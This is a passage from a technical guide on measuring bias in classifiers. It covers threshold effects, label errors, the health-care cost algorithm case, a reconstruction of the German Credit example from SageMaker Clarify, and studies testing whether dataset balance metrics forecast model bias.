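For conditional acceptance, the same summary table treats a positive value as possible bias against group d, while AWS's *Difference in Conditional Acceptance (DCAcc)* treats it as possible bias against group a. The second reading is right, because a high ratio means that the model predicts fewer acceptances than the labels contain. AWS's *Difference in Conditional Rejection (DCR)* gives both readings on one page. Reporting each group's rate next to the difference avoids most of these problems.

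### Thresholds and test records

A metric's value depends on the threshold, even when the formula and sign convention are fixed. *Measuring Group Fairness*, a tutorial, cuts the ten-point COMPAS scale at 5, where medium risk begins. The tutorial could equally have used 8, where high risk begins, which would have given fewer defendants a positive prediction.

Suppose the college's counts so far came from a threshold of 0.5, and that at 0.7 the model accepts 45 Californians, 40 of them labeled "accept", and 15 Floridians, 10 of them labeled "accept".

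| Metric (California minus Florida, except DI) | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| DPPL | −0.15 | 0.075 |
| DI | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy difference | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Recall difference | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| Specificity difference | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Precision difference | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With the same model and applicants, the stricter threshold reverses the signs of DPPL and the recall difference and brings DI below 0.8. If the college might change its threshold, an analyst should also test nearby ones. AIF360 can avoid the threshold by adding up scores instead of counting decisions. For example, its "generalized" true positive rate is the average score of people with a positive label. Such metrics are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure disparities in the decisions applicants receive.

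Records that the model has not seen in training give a better test of bias. Suppose a model had memorised the labels of all 300 applicants. Its accuracy, recall, specificity and precision on those applicants would be 100% in both states, so the differences between the states on these metrics would all be zero. On next year's applicants the model might do much worse, and worse for one state than for the other. AWS defines the labels in its formulas as those "in a training dataset", but an analyst who tests on the training records will usually understate the model's errors.

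The pool of applicants can also change after the test. Hardt and colleagues describe how Clarify recomputes the metrics on live data, as often as every hour, and compares them with a range the user has set. A small batch of new records can push a metric out of the range by chance, so Clarify checks whether the range overlaps the metric's 95% confidence interval, which it estimates by repeatedly resampling the new records.

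### When the labels are wrong

Label-based metrics count every mismatch between prediction and label as the model's error. Suppose again that the experts wrongly rejected 10 qualified Floridians. Those 10 are among Florida's 30 false positives if the model accepted them, or among the 50 true negatives if it learned the experts' harshness and rejected them too.

| Metric (California minus Florida) | Recorded labels | Corrected, if the model accepted the 10 | Corrected, if the model rejected the 10 |
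|---|---|---|---|
| DPPL | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Accuracy difference | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Recall difference | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| Specificity difference | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Precision difference | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

If the model accepted the 10, the recorded labels make it look less reliable for Floridians than it is. The last column is more worrying, because the model misses a third of the qualified Floridians but the recorded labels give it perfect recall for Florida. This happens because the model and the experts made the same mistakes. A classifier trained on the experts' decisions is likely to pick up some of their mistakes.

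### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known real case came to light in 2019, when *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial tool used by US health systems. The tool helped them choose patients with complex needs for programmes that offered dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year.

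The researchers obtained the risk scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical cost in the coming year, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need.

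Obermeyer and colleagues tested the scores' calibration for cost and for illness by comparing the average outcomes of Black and White patients with the same score.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

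The algorithm's scores showed almost no bias when compared with cost, the label it was trained on. When the scores were compared with illness, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The results differ because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost would understate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the cost difference to barriers such as transport and work, and to patients' relationships with doctors and the health system.

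A simulation of the effect on selection replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A count of chronic conditions may also be an imperfect label, since people who visit doctors less get fewer diagnoses. This probably hides illness among Black patients, which would make the real gap larger than the measured one. Laboratory results and vital signs, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.

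### Changing, checking or avoiding the labels

The most direct remedy is to use a better label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models to predict three different outcomes. They trained each model in the same way on two thirds of their data and tested it on the remaining third. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black share of top 3% by risk | Share of all costs in that top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that top 3% |
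|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. But the model trained on illness was worse at finding expensive patients, and cutting costs was one of the programme's aims. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

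Human review was a much weaker remedy. Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been chosen at random within each band of scores.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* suggests asking whether the outcome a model predicts is a suitable stand-in for patients' needs, which requires no relabelling. A team that can't relabel everything can also check a sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used a tool called AEquity to compare the same three kinds of label on 1,024 patients, balanced by race, who made up 3% of the available data. According to the study, this sample was enough to identify the label that minimised the bias.

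The college could have a second panel re-read some applications. These should include applications on which the model and the first experts agreed, because re-reading only the disagreements would miss any mistakes that the model and the experts shared. If the panel re-read 25 of Florida's 50 true negatives and found 5 applicants who met the standard, the best estimate for all 50 would be 10, but with a sample that small the real number could easily be 5 or 15.

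The last option is to use only metrics that need no labels. Errors in the test labels don't affect DPPL, DI and the fliptest, but these metrics also can't show whether a difference in treatment matches a difference in need or merit. In two examples from AWS, a model approves loans for 60 of 100 middle-aged applicants and 30 of 50 others, so DPPL is zero in both. The labels contain 70 approvals for the middle-aged applicants and 20 for the others in the first example, and 50 and 40 in the second. The difference in conditional acceptance is 0.5 in the first example and −0.5 in the second.

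The health-care algorithm would also have passed these tests, and only a comparison with a better measure of illness showed its bias. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, which makes DI about 1.6 in their favour. In the simulation that removed the gap in illness, DI would have been about 6.4. The fliptest would probably have found little bias, since the algorithm didn't use race and would have given similar scores to patients with similar claims.

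## A worked comparison on German credit data

Hardt and colleagues test both kinds of metric on the German Credit data, which covers 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. The label is "good" if the borrower paid every instalment on time and "bad" otherwise. Researchers still use the data. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, found it in 35 papers on fairness, more than any other dataset except Adult and COMPAS, and *Representation Fidelity* (2026) builds a new collection of loan applications from it.

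Hardt and colleagues treat "good" as the positive label and people coded as foreign workers as group d. Everyone else is group a. (The codes turn out to be the wrong way round. This doesn't change the arithmetic, so the groups are just a and d until the end of the comparison.)

Before training, CI is −0.94, which means that almost everyone is in group d, but DPL is close to zero at −0.055, and Hardt and colleagues call the results "encouraging". They then train an XGBoost model and run it on held-out validation records. DI is 0.73, which they read as bias against foreign workers, and they suggest correcting it before anyone uses the model.

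This looks like a textbook case of a fair dataset producing an unfair model. However, group a probably had only six people in it.

### Recovering the counts

Hardt and colleagues have published the metrics but not the counts behind them. The counts below are reconstructed from the metrics, which are ratios of whole numbers. The paper gives enough of them to make this possible.

1. With a CI of −0.94, group a makes up (1 − 0.94) / 2 = 3% of the records. In a validation set of 200, that is 6 people, which leaves 194 in group d.
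2. DPPL equals group a's selection rate times (1 − DI). The paper gives 0.27 for DPPL and 0.73 for DI, so group a's selection rate is 0.27 / 0.27 = 1. The model accepted all six.
3. The difference in conditional acceptance, which compares base rate divided by selection rate, is −0.32. Writing q for group a's base rate, q − (q + 0.055) / 0.73 = −0.32, so q is about 0.66. Four of the six had good labels.
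4. Group d's base rate is then about 0.722, or 140 of 194. A recall of 0.87 gives 122 true positives, and the selection rate and precision give 142 acceptances.

| Group | Label | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Good | 4 (TP) | 0 (FN) | 4 |
| a | Bad | 2 (FP) | 0 (TN) | 2 |
| d | Good | 122 (TP) | 18 (FN) | 140 |
| d | Bad | 20 (FP) | 34 (TN) | 54 |

These counts reproduce the published values:

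| Metric | Calculation | Result | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI | (6 − 194) / 200 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| DPL | 4/6 − 140/194 | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| DPPL | 6/6 − 142/194 | 0.268 | 0.27 |
| DI | (142/194) / (6/6) | 0.732 | 0.73 |
| Recall difference | 4/4 − 122/140 | 0.129 | 0.13 |
| Precision difference | 4/6 − 122/142 | −0.192 | −0.19 |
| Accuracy difference | 4/6 − 156/194 | −0.137 | −0.14 |
| Conditional acceptance | 4/6 − 140/142 | −0.319 | −0.32 |
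| Treatment equality | 18/20 − 0/2 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

With groups of 6 and 194, no other whole numbers fit. The group sizes are less certain, because datasets of different sizes can have the same ratios. 100 records with 3 people in group a would give the same table, and so would 400 records with 12.

The best evidence for 200 records comes from AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Clarify Detects Bias*, the post that launched the tool. It analyses the same dataset with the groups swapped and gives a CI of 0.9225, which fits 800 records split into 769 and 31. The full dataset splits into 963 and 37, which would leave 194 and 6 in the remaining 200. Holding back a fifth of the data is also common practice, and AWS's *Credit risk prediction and explainability with Amazon SageMaker*, a worked example on a corrected version of the data, does so too.

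The paper gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.0034, but it should be 0.0018 on these counts. The code would produce 0.0034 if it compared each group with the label distribution of all 200 records instead of the midpoint between the two groups' distributions. These two reference distributions are quite far apart because group d makes up 97% of the records.

### What six people can show

DI compares group d's selection rate of 73% with group a's 100%, and the 100% is six acceptances out of six. A single different decision would have changed the conclusion:

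| Accepted in group a | DPPL | DI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 5 of 6 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 4 of 6 | −0.07 | 1.10 |

With one rejection, DI would have passed the 0.8 threshold. With two, the gap would have reversed. Two of the six were labeled bad, so a model that classified group a perfectly would have rejected both and produced the last row.

A confidence interval quantifies this uncertainty. If the model's underlying selection rate for people like those in group a is p, it accepts six in a row with probability p⁶. The exact 95% interval excludes values of p for which this probability is below 2.5%. Since 0.54⁶ is about 0.025, the interval runs from 0.54 to 1. Group d's interval, from 0.66 to 0.79, lies entirely inside group a's, so we can't tell from these records which group the model favours.

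Fisher's exact test leads to the same conclusion. The model accepted 148 of the 200 people. If it had chosen them at random, all six members of group a would have been accepted about 16% of the time. This one-sided p-value counts only gaps in group a's favour. Including results in the other direction that are at least as unlikely raises it to 34%.

The usual formula for a margin of error understates the uncertainty here. It contains the term q̂(1 − q̂)/n for each group, which is zero when q̂ is 1, so group a appears to contribute no uncertainty and DPPL appears to be 0.27 ± 0.06. The bootstrap, the resampling method that Clarify uses on live data, has the same weakness, because any resample of six accepted people contains only accepted people. A bootstrap interval for DI would run from about 0.67 to 0.79, which makes the evidence for a ratio below 0.8 look stronger than it is.

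An exact interval, or another method designed for small samples, avoids this problem. For a group in which the model accepts everyone, the exact interval's lower limit is 0.025^(1/n). This is 0.54 for 6 people, 0.74 for 12 and 0.91 for 37, the most available in the whole dataset.

### Metrics that divide by zero

The difference in conditional rejection is also blank in the published table. For group d, the ratio of bad labels to predicted rejections is 54/52, or 1.04. For group a it is 2/0, because the model rejected nobody in that group.

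The difference in precision of rejections should have been blank too. Group d's value is 34/52 = 0.65, and group a's is 0/0. The paper gives a difference of 0.65, which comes from treating 0/0 as zero. A reader would take this for a very large gap in how reliable the model's rejections are, but the model rejected no one in group a. AWS's launch post confirms the order of subtraction, since it also subtracts group a's rate from group d's.

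Treatment equality was also nearly undefined. Its value of 0.9 is 18/20 for group d minus 0/2 for group a. A better model that correctly rejected the two bad credits in group a would have made that group's ratio 0/0, leaving the metric undefined.

The counterfactual fliptest can be computed here, but it adds no information. Since the model accepted everyone in group a, all 52 people it rejected in group d count as flips, whatever their features. The result is 52/194 = 0.27, the same magnitude as DPPL. (The paper prints it as −0.27, although its formula gives a positive number.) DI, DPPL and the fliptest all reflect the same fact here, that the model accepted everyone in group a and 73% of group d.

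Software should return "undefined" whenever a denominator is zero, together with the counts. A zero or an empty cell leaves the reader to guess.

### The labels in all 1,000 records

Six people are also too few to measure a base rate. Four good labels out of six gives an exact 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.96. Each person's label in group a changes DPL by 0.17, so the metric can take only widely spaced values. With 140 good labels in group d, the closest DPL could get to zero was −0.055, the result that Hardt and colleagues found encouraging, and the next closest was 0.11.

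The full dataset shows how misleading that was. Penn State's *Analysis of German Credit Data* lists the share of good and bad credits in each category. Its two column headings are swapped, since the percentages give whole numbers of people only if the first column holds the 300 bad credits. The small group then has 4 of the 300 bad credits (1.33%) and 33 of the 700 good ones (4.71%).

In the small group, 33 of the 37 people had good labels (89%), compared with 667 of the other 963 (69%), so DPL is 0.199. If the two groups had the same underlying rate of good labels, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

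The launch post's figures allow a further comparison. Its DPL, −0.214 with the groups swapped, fits only one pair of counts for groups of 31 and 769. In this table, group a is always the small group, and the rows marked "remaining" come from subtracting the other counts from the totals:

| Records | Good labels, group a | Good labels, group d | DPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues' 200 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 140 of 194 (72%) | −0.055 |
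| Remaining 800 | 29 of 31 (94%) | 527 of 769 (69%) | 0.250 |
| Launch post's 800 | 28 of 31 (90%) | 530 of 769 (69%) | 0.214 |
| Remaining 200 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 137 of 194 (71%) | 0.127 |
| All 1,000 | 33 of 37 (89%) | 667 of 963 (69%) | 0.199 |

Only the first row is near zero. Hardt and colleagues happened to get two of the four bad credits in their draw of six people, and a random draw of six from the 37 has about a 12% chance of including two or more.

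The second row changes how to interpret the example. If the model learned from those 800 records, its DPPL of 0.27 on the validation records is close to the training data's DPL of 0.25. The "encouraging" check missed this gap because it used the validation records, whose CI is −0.94, compared with −0.92 for the other 800. With six people in the test, the match between 0.25 and 0.27 could be chance. Still, we need not assume that training created a disparity that was absent from the data.

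In the launch post, AWS computes a DPPL of −0.188 on the training data and concludes that XGBoost slightly reduced the bias. The published decimals imply that the model's predictions matched 764 of the 800 training labels, so DPPL had little room to differ from DPL. In the reconstruction of the validation results, the predictions match 160 of 200 labels.

AWS also misreads the sign of the DPL. A negative DPL means that group d has the larger share of good labels, and 28 of the 31 people in group d had good labels. AWS takes it to mean that group d, which it calls domestic workers, has the smaller share.

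### Who the groups were

The 37 people recorded as domestic workers were actually the foreign workers. Fabris and colleagues report that the popular version of the dataset reverses the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a German bank appear to be German. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019), the older one has "severe errors in the coding information". In Hardt and colleagues' example, then, the model accepted all six foreign workers and 73% of everyone else, and any correction for bias against foreign workers would have penalised them.

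Switching to a bigger group is not always possible with this dataset. Many papers compare men with women, but Fabris and colleagues explain that nobody can recover the borrowers' sex, because one code covers both single men and women who are or have been married. AWS's later example uses age instead, with a cut-off of 40. By Penn State's figures, the 299 borrowers aged 40 or older had a base rate of 74%, against 68% for younger borrowers. The difference is 5.6 points with a margin of error of about 6, which is not enough to establish a gap but rules out a very large one.

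Even the DPL of 0.199 describes the sample better than it describes the bank's borrowers, because whoever compiled the data deliberately included a far higher share of bad credits than the bank had. If only 5% of the bank's loans went bad, instead of the 30% in the data, reweighting the records to match would give bad-credit rates of 1.5% for foreign workers and 5.2% for everyone else, and DPL would shrink to 0.037. The data also leaves out applicants the bank refused. If the bank lent only to the safest foreign applicants, their good record may partly reflect stricter screening.

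### Reading the two kinds together

The German example suggests an order for reading pre-training and post-training metrics side by side.

1. **Use the same records for both.** DPL and DPPL are directly comparable only if they describe the same people, preferably people the model did not see in training. The training data needs its own DPL as well, because those are the labels the model learned from. Here the two values of DPL would have been −0.055 and 0.25, and the difference would have been a warning in itself.

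2. **Look at the group sizes before any metric.** The relevant size is the number in each denominator, which shrinks quickly. Group a has six people for the base rate and selection rate, four for recall, two for specificity and none for the precision of rejections. A metric with nobody in its denominator is undefined, and one with two people is hardly better.

3. **Add intervals.** Newcombe's method, which combines a small-sample interval for each group, gives a range of −0.13 to 0.33 for DPPL. A range that includes substantial gaps in both directions calls for more data, and the sample sizes for a large audit show how much more. With a fixed dataset, an analyst can use cross-validation: split the 1,000 records into five parts, and train five models that each predict the part they did not see. All 37 foreign workers then have a usable prediction. The result describes the training method,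 though, and the final model may differ.

4. **Compare DPL with DPPL through the error term.** By the identity that links them, the two differ by group a's error term minus group d's, which here is 2/6 − (20 − 18)/194 = 0.323. Adding it to −0.055 gives the DPPL of 0.268. Nearly all of the apparent change from fair labels to unfair predictions therefore comes from two loans, both to foreign workers who did not repay on time and whom the model accepted. An analyst could read both files in a few minutes.

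## How well dataset metrics forecast a model's bias

One dataset with six people in a group is too little evidence to show whether dataset metrics usually forecast a model's bias. Three research teams have tested this on a larger scale by altering datasets, training models on them, and measuring bias before and after training.

### Forecasts from unaltered data

Ceccon and colleagues compared groups in seven datasets, splitting Adult once by sex and once by marital status, for a total of eight comparisons. Before altering the data, they trained a logistic regression on each tabular dataset and a neural network on each of the two medical image datasets, leaving out the group column. The model results below are averages over ten repetitions. DPL is the difference between the base rates they published for the two groups.

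| Comparison (group a, group d) | Group d's share | Proxy AUC | DPL | DPPL | Recall difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: men, women | 32% | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Adult: married, unmarried | 52% | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| COMPAS: white, Black | 60% | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Crime in US communities: white, other | 42% | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Folktables (US employment): white, other | 11% | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
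| German credit: over 25, younger | 19% | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Chest X-rays: men, women | 46% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Skin photographs: lighter, darker skin | 14% | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

(The published table gives white defendants 60% of COMPAS, but other counts of the same data have more Black defendants than white ones, so the two shares are probably the wrong way round. They are reversed here.)

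Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order of one column predicts the order of another. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Dataset metric | Rank correlation with DPPL | Rank correlation with recall difference |
|---|---|---|
| DPL | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Proxy AUC | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Class imbalance | −0.46 | −0.48 |

With only eight comparisons, a correlation must be about 0.74 or larger in size to be unlikely to occur by chance, and only DPL's correlation is that large. When used as a direct estimate of DPPL, DPL was wrong by 5 percentage points on average and by 13 in the worst case, COMPAS. Proxy strength alone had almost no predictive value. For example, a patient's sex could be predicted almost perfectly from the X-rays, but the X-rays had the smallest gaps.

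This is the easiest setting for DPL because the test records came from the same source as the training records and had much the same gap in their labels. Any reasonably accurate model would reproduce some of that gap.

### Controlled bias in photographs of faces

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, created the bias themselves. Their models sorted photographs of faces into seven categories, such as happy, angry and neutral. The photographs came from AffectNet, a collection of about 283,000 training images from the internet, and another model estimated each person's apparent gender and race. Starting from balanced subsets, the researchers introduced three kinds of imbalance:

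- One group became larger or smaller across all emotions.
- One group became more or less common among happy faces only.
- One group became more common among angry faces and less common among sad ones, or the reverse.

Each kind came in 11 strengths for gender and 11 for race, for a total of 66 datasets. For each attribute, the number of photographs with each emotion stayed the same across datasets, so differences in dataset size could not explain the results. The researchers trained three networks on each dataset with different random seeds, 198 in all, and tested them on AffectNet's own 3,488 test photographs.

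They measured unequal group sizes by the distance from an equal split, which for two groups is half the size of class imbalance. For the association between group and label they used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. With two groups and two labels, V is DPL on another scale:

V = |DPL| × √[(share of group a × share of group d) / (q × (1 − q))]

Here q is the base rate of the whole dataset. For the college applicants, V is 0.10 × √(0.222 / 0.196) = 0.107.

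V had a rank correlation above 0.53 with all seven model bias metrics. The highest was 0.70, with a version of demographic parity for several labels. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.70 means that in a pair of these datasets, the one with the higher V produces the more biased model about three times in four. This rate is probably optimistic for a team with one model, because Dominguez-Catena and colleagues averaged three training runs before calculating the correlations.

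Across all the datasets, unequal group size correlated only weakly with model bias, with absolute values below 0.15. But in two thirds of the datasets, the researchers deliberately varied something else, which had a stronger effect. Among the datasets where group size was the only bias, the correlation reached 0.83 for a metric that compares each group's recall with that of the best-recognised group. It dropped to roughly 0.7 without the most extreme datasets, which lacked at least one group entirely.

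The dataset metrics also wrongly ranked the datasets with altered happy faces as more biased than those with altered angry and sad faces. Most of the model metrics gave the opposite order, except near the extremes. A likely reason is that a network can tell angry faces from sad ones by gender alone if every angry face is a woman's and every sad face a man's. V averages over the whole table of groups and emotions, so it doesn't distinguish this arrangement from a less harmful one.

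Balanced data didn't bring the measured bias to zero, especially for race. Some of the remaining bias is probably noise, because the metrics use the largest gap among five racial groups, and the test set has only about 36 Black faces per emotion if its racial mix matches the training set's.

### Removing people and flipping labels

Ceccon and colleagues removed some or all of group d from the training data, or changed some or all of the group's positive labels to negative. They did not change the test data. The table gives the resulting recall difference.

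| Comparison | Unaltered | All of group d removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Folktables | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German credit | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
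| Skin photographs | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

In Adult, flipping the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the training data. Across the eight comparisons, removing all of group d clearly widened the gap only for sex in Adult and in the X-rays. Removing 80% of the group, a more realistic shortage, changed the gap by at most 3 points.

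A group's absence from the training data matters little if the features relate to the label similarly for everyone, because a model can then learn the relationship from group a. The absence can even raise recall for the missing group. Without unmarried people in the training data, recall for unmarried high earners rose from 29% to 37%, presumably because the model no longer learned that people like them rarely earn much.

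Wrong labels do more harm, but how much harm depends on how well other features act as proxies for a person's group. When all of the women's positive labels in Adult were changed to negative, recall fell from 53% to 5% for women but only from 61% to 60% for men. The other features reveal sex so well that the model could apply the error to women alone. COMPAS has weak proxies, so the same change lowered recall for both groups, from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The gap between the groups barely changed, although the model now missed most of the positive cases in both.

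Across the eight comparisons, the rank correlation between proxy AUC and the increase in the recall difference after flipping every positive label was 0.85. On unaltered data, proxy AUC was almost unrelated to the recall difference. Strong proxies are therefore better understood as amplifying label bias than as a source of bias. Removing the features most closely related to group membership reduced the effect of flipped labels on the recall difference.

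When biases were combined, with 20% of the positive labels flipped, leaving group d out altogether gave a smaller recall difference than including it in six of the eight comparisons. Most of these improvements are within the variation between repetitions, and only the one for marital status, 0.13, is clearly larger. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They advise using scarce, carefully labelled records from a small group for testing before using them for training.

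The experiment also removed people at random, so those who remained were still typical of their group. When a hospital or lender has failed to reach part of a population, the people in its data may not be.

### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues combine three measurements into a Data Bias Profile: class imbalance (under another name), proxy AUC, and separation difference, which is meant to detect label bias without a clean set of labels.

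To calculate separation difference, an analyst first trains a classifier to predict the label. The analyst then pairs Californians labelled "accept" with Floridians labelled "reject", finds how often the accepted person gets the higher score, and subtracts the same frequency with the states swapped. The analyst also subtracts the classifier's AUC within one state from its AUC within the other. Separation difference is the average of these two results, and a high value means that positives and negatives are harder to tell apart in group d. Mislabelling can cause this, because good applicants with "reject" labels look like good applicants with "accept" labels.

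Strictly speaking, part of the profile is a post-training metric because it requires predictions of the label. But the predictions can come from any simple classifier, so an analyst can calculate the profile before building the model that a college or bank will use.

In tests with deliberately added bias, each metric mostly responded to the type of bias it was designed to measure and stayed fairly stable when the researchers added other types. The exception was the COMPAS dataset, where separation difference barely rose as they flipped more labels.

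The evidence that the profile predicts a model's bias is much weaker. It comes from two datasets chosen for contrast, which illustrate the method but can't establish how often it is right. For marital status in Adult, the profile showed strong proxies and signs of label bias, and the model had large gaps between groups. Removing the strongest proxy shrank those gaps considerably. For Folktables, the profile showed only mild problems, the gaps were small, and removing a proxy made little difference.

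The profile can be used to rank datasets, but it has no thresholds for deciding whether a dataset passes or fails. Separation difference also can't distinguish mislabelling from a real difference in how predictable two groups are.

### The Turin studies

Researchers at the Polytechnic University of Turin viewed group size more favourably as a warning sign. They used four indices, borrowed from fields such as ecology, that measure how balanced the groups are without using the labels. Each index runs from 0, when there is only one group, to 1, when all groups are the same size. The simplest, the imbalance ratio, is the size of the smallest group divided by that of the largest.

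*A data quality approach to the identification of discrimination risk* (Vetrò, Torchiano and Mecati, 2021) compared the indices with unfairness for 30 combinations of attribute and prediction task from six datasets. Negative correlations are expected, since more balance should mean less unfairness. The imbalance ratio performed best, with a rank correlation of −0.51 with gaps in selection rates and −0.67 with gaps in recall. For gaps in false positive rates, its correlation was only −0.29, and the Gini index's was zero.

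Using the same cut-off of 0.33 for all four indices caused problems. With two groups, each index depends only on the size of the class imbalance, so 0.33 corresponds to a different share for the smaller group on each index. Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano (2022) later proposed a separate cut-off for each index in *Detecting Risk of Biased Output with Balance Measures*.

| Index | Value for the college | Smaller group's share at 0.33 | 2022 cut-off | Smaller group's share at that cut-off |
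|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 0.92 | 6% | 0.50 | 11% |
| Gini | 0.89 | 9% | 0.40 | 11% |
| Simpson | 0.80 | 15% | 0.30 | 13% |
| Imbalance ratio | 0.50 | 25% | 0.15 | 13% |

With two groups, the four cut-offs from 2022 are nearly equivalent, since all signal a concern when the smaller group makes up less than 11% to 13% of the data. They came from 4,500 versions of five datasets, altered to vary the proportions of men and women. Unfairness was generally higher when the groups were very unbalanced and levelled off as balance increased, sometimes with small rises along the way.

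In *Identifying Imbalance Thresholds in Input Data*, Mecati, Adrignola and colleagues (2022) chose imbalance cut-offs on one collection of altered datasets and tested them on a second, with four types of model and 41,600 classifications. For attributes with two groups, the cut-offs correctly predicted whether a classification would exceed the unfairness limit about 70% of the time. They flagged about 75% of the classifications that exceeded the limit, but also about 70% of those that didn't. About 85% of the flagged classifications exceeded the limit.

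These averages roughly fit the following counts for every 100 classifications:

| | Over the unfairness limit | Within the limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (low balance) | 63 | 11 | 74 |
| Not flagged | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Flagging every classification as unfair would have been right 84 times, compared with 68 for the cut-offs. Of the 26 classifications that passed the balance check, 21 exceeded the limit for unfairness. Some combinations of index, model and fairness metric did better than the average, particularly for gaps in recall. For attributes with more than two groups, the average cut-off was slightly worse than guessing, since it flagged about 60% of unfair classifications and 65% of fair ones.

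Mecati, Torchiano and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Imbalance on Intersectional Protected Attributes and on Target Variable*, included the label in a balance index by measuring balance across every combination of group and label in a Taiwanese credit card dataset. For sex and education separately, adding the label helped to detect gaps in precision but made gaps in selection and error rates harder to detect. This may be because such an index also falls when one label is rare, as default is in this dataset (22%), even if the groups default equally often. Cramér's V avoids this because it measures only the association between group and label.

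### Why the test set matters

The Turin team altered each dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, so when they reduced women to 1% of the data, women also made up about 1% of the test set. Ceccon et al. and Dominguez-Catena et al. altered only the training data.

A tiny test group produces large gaps by chance. The Turin studies measure each gap by its absolute size, so chance gaps in opposite directions can't cancel. Suppose a model selects 70% of both groups in the long run, so its true gap is zero. The average size of the measured gap would still be:

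| Smaller group's share | Test set of 300 | Test set of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The results from the 4,500 datasets fit this pattern. Unfairness rose as balance fell in the German credit data and two sets of Portuguese school records, whose test sets have at most 300 people. Mecati and colleagues found less unfairness in the credit card and Adult data, which have at least 9,000 test records each, even at extremely low balance. The indices were therefore probably detecting, in part, a shortage of people in the test set rather than the model's treatment of them. The same problem affects the 2021 correlations. That study's largest recall gap, 0.53, was for foreign workers in the German data, and a test set of 300 would have about 11 of them.

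Ceccon and colleagues average signed differences over ten repetitions, so chance gaps mostly cancel out. This is probably the main reason removing a whole group had so little effect in their study.

The teams do agree on selection rates. In the study with 41,600 classifications, the correlation between balance and the selection-rate gap was 0.01 for two groups. We should expect this, because resampling men and women at random changes class imbalance but leaves each group's base rate, and therefore DPL, about the same.

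A biased test set can hide label bias as well as exaggerate the effect of group size. Ceccon and colleagues flipped the training labels of all high-earning women but kept the test labels correct, and found that the model missed 95% of high-earning women. If they had flipped the test labels too, no woman would have had a positive label, so recall for women would have been undefined and rejecting nearly all of them would have counted as high accuracy.

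### Same data, different models

If the dataset determined a model's bias, different models trained on it would have similar gaps. Ceccon and colleagues trained three types of model on each dataset, and when the data was unaltered, the gaps were often similar. The models' DPPLs were within 0.01 of each other for Adult and ranged from 0.21 to 0.26 for COMPAS.

The models diverged more when the data was incomplete. The crime dataset without any of group d gave these results:

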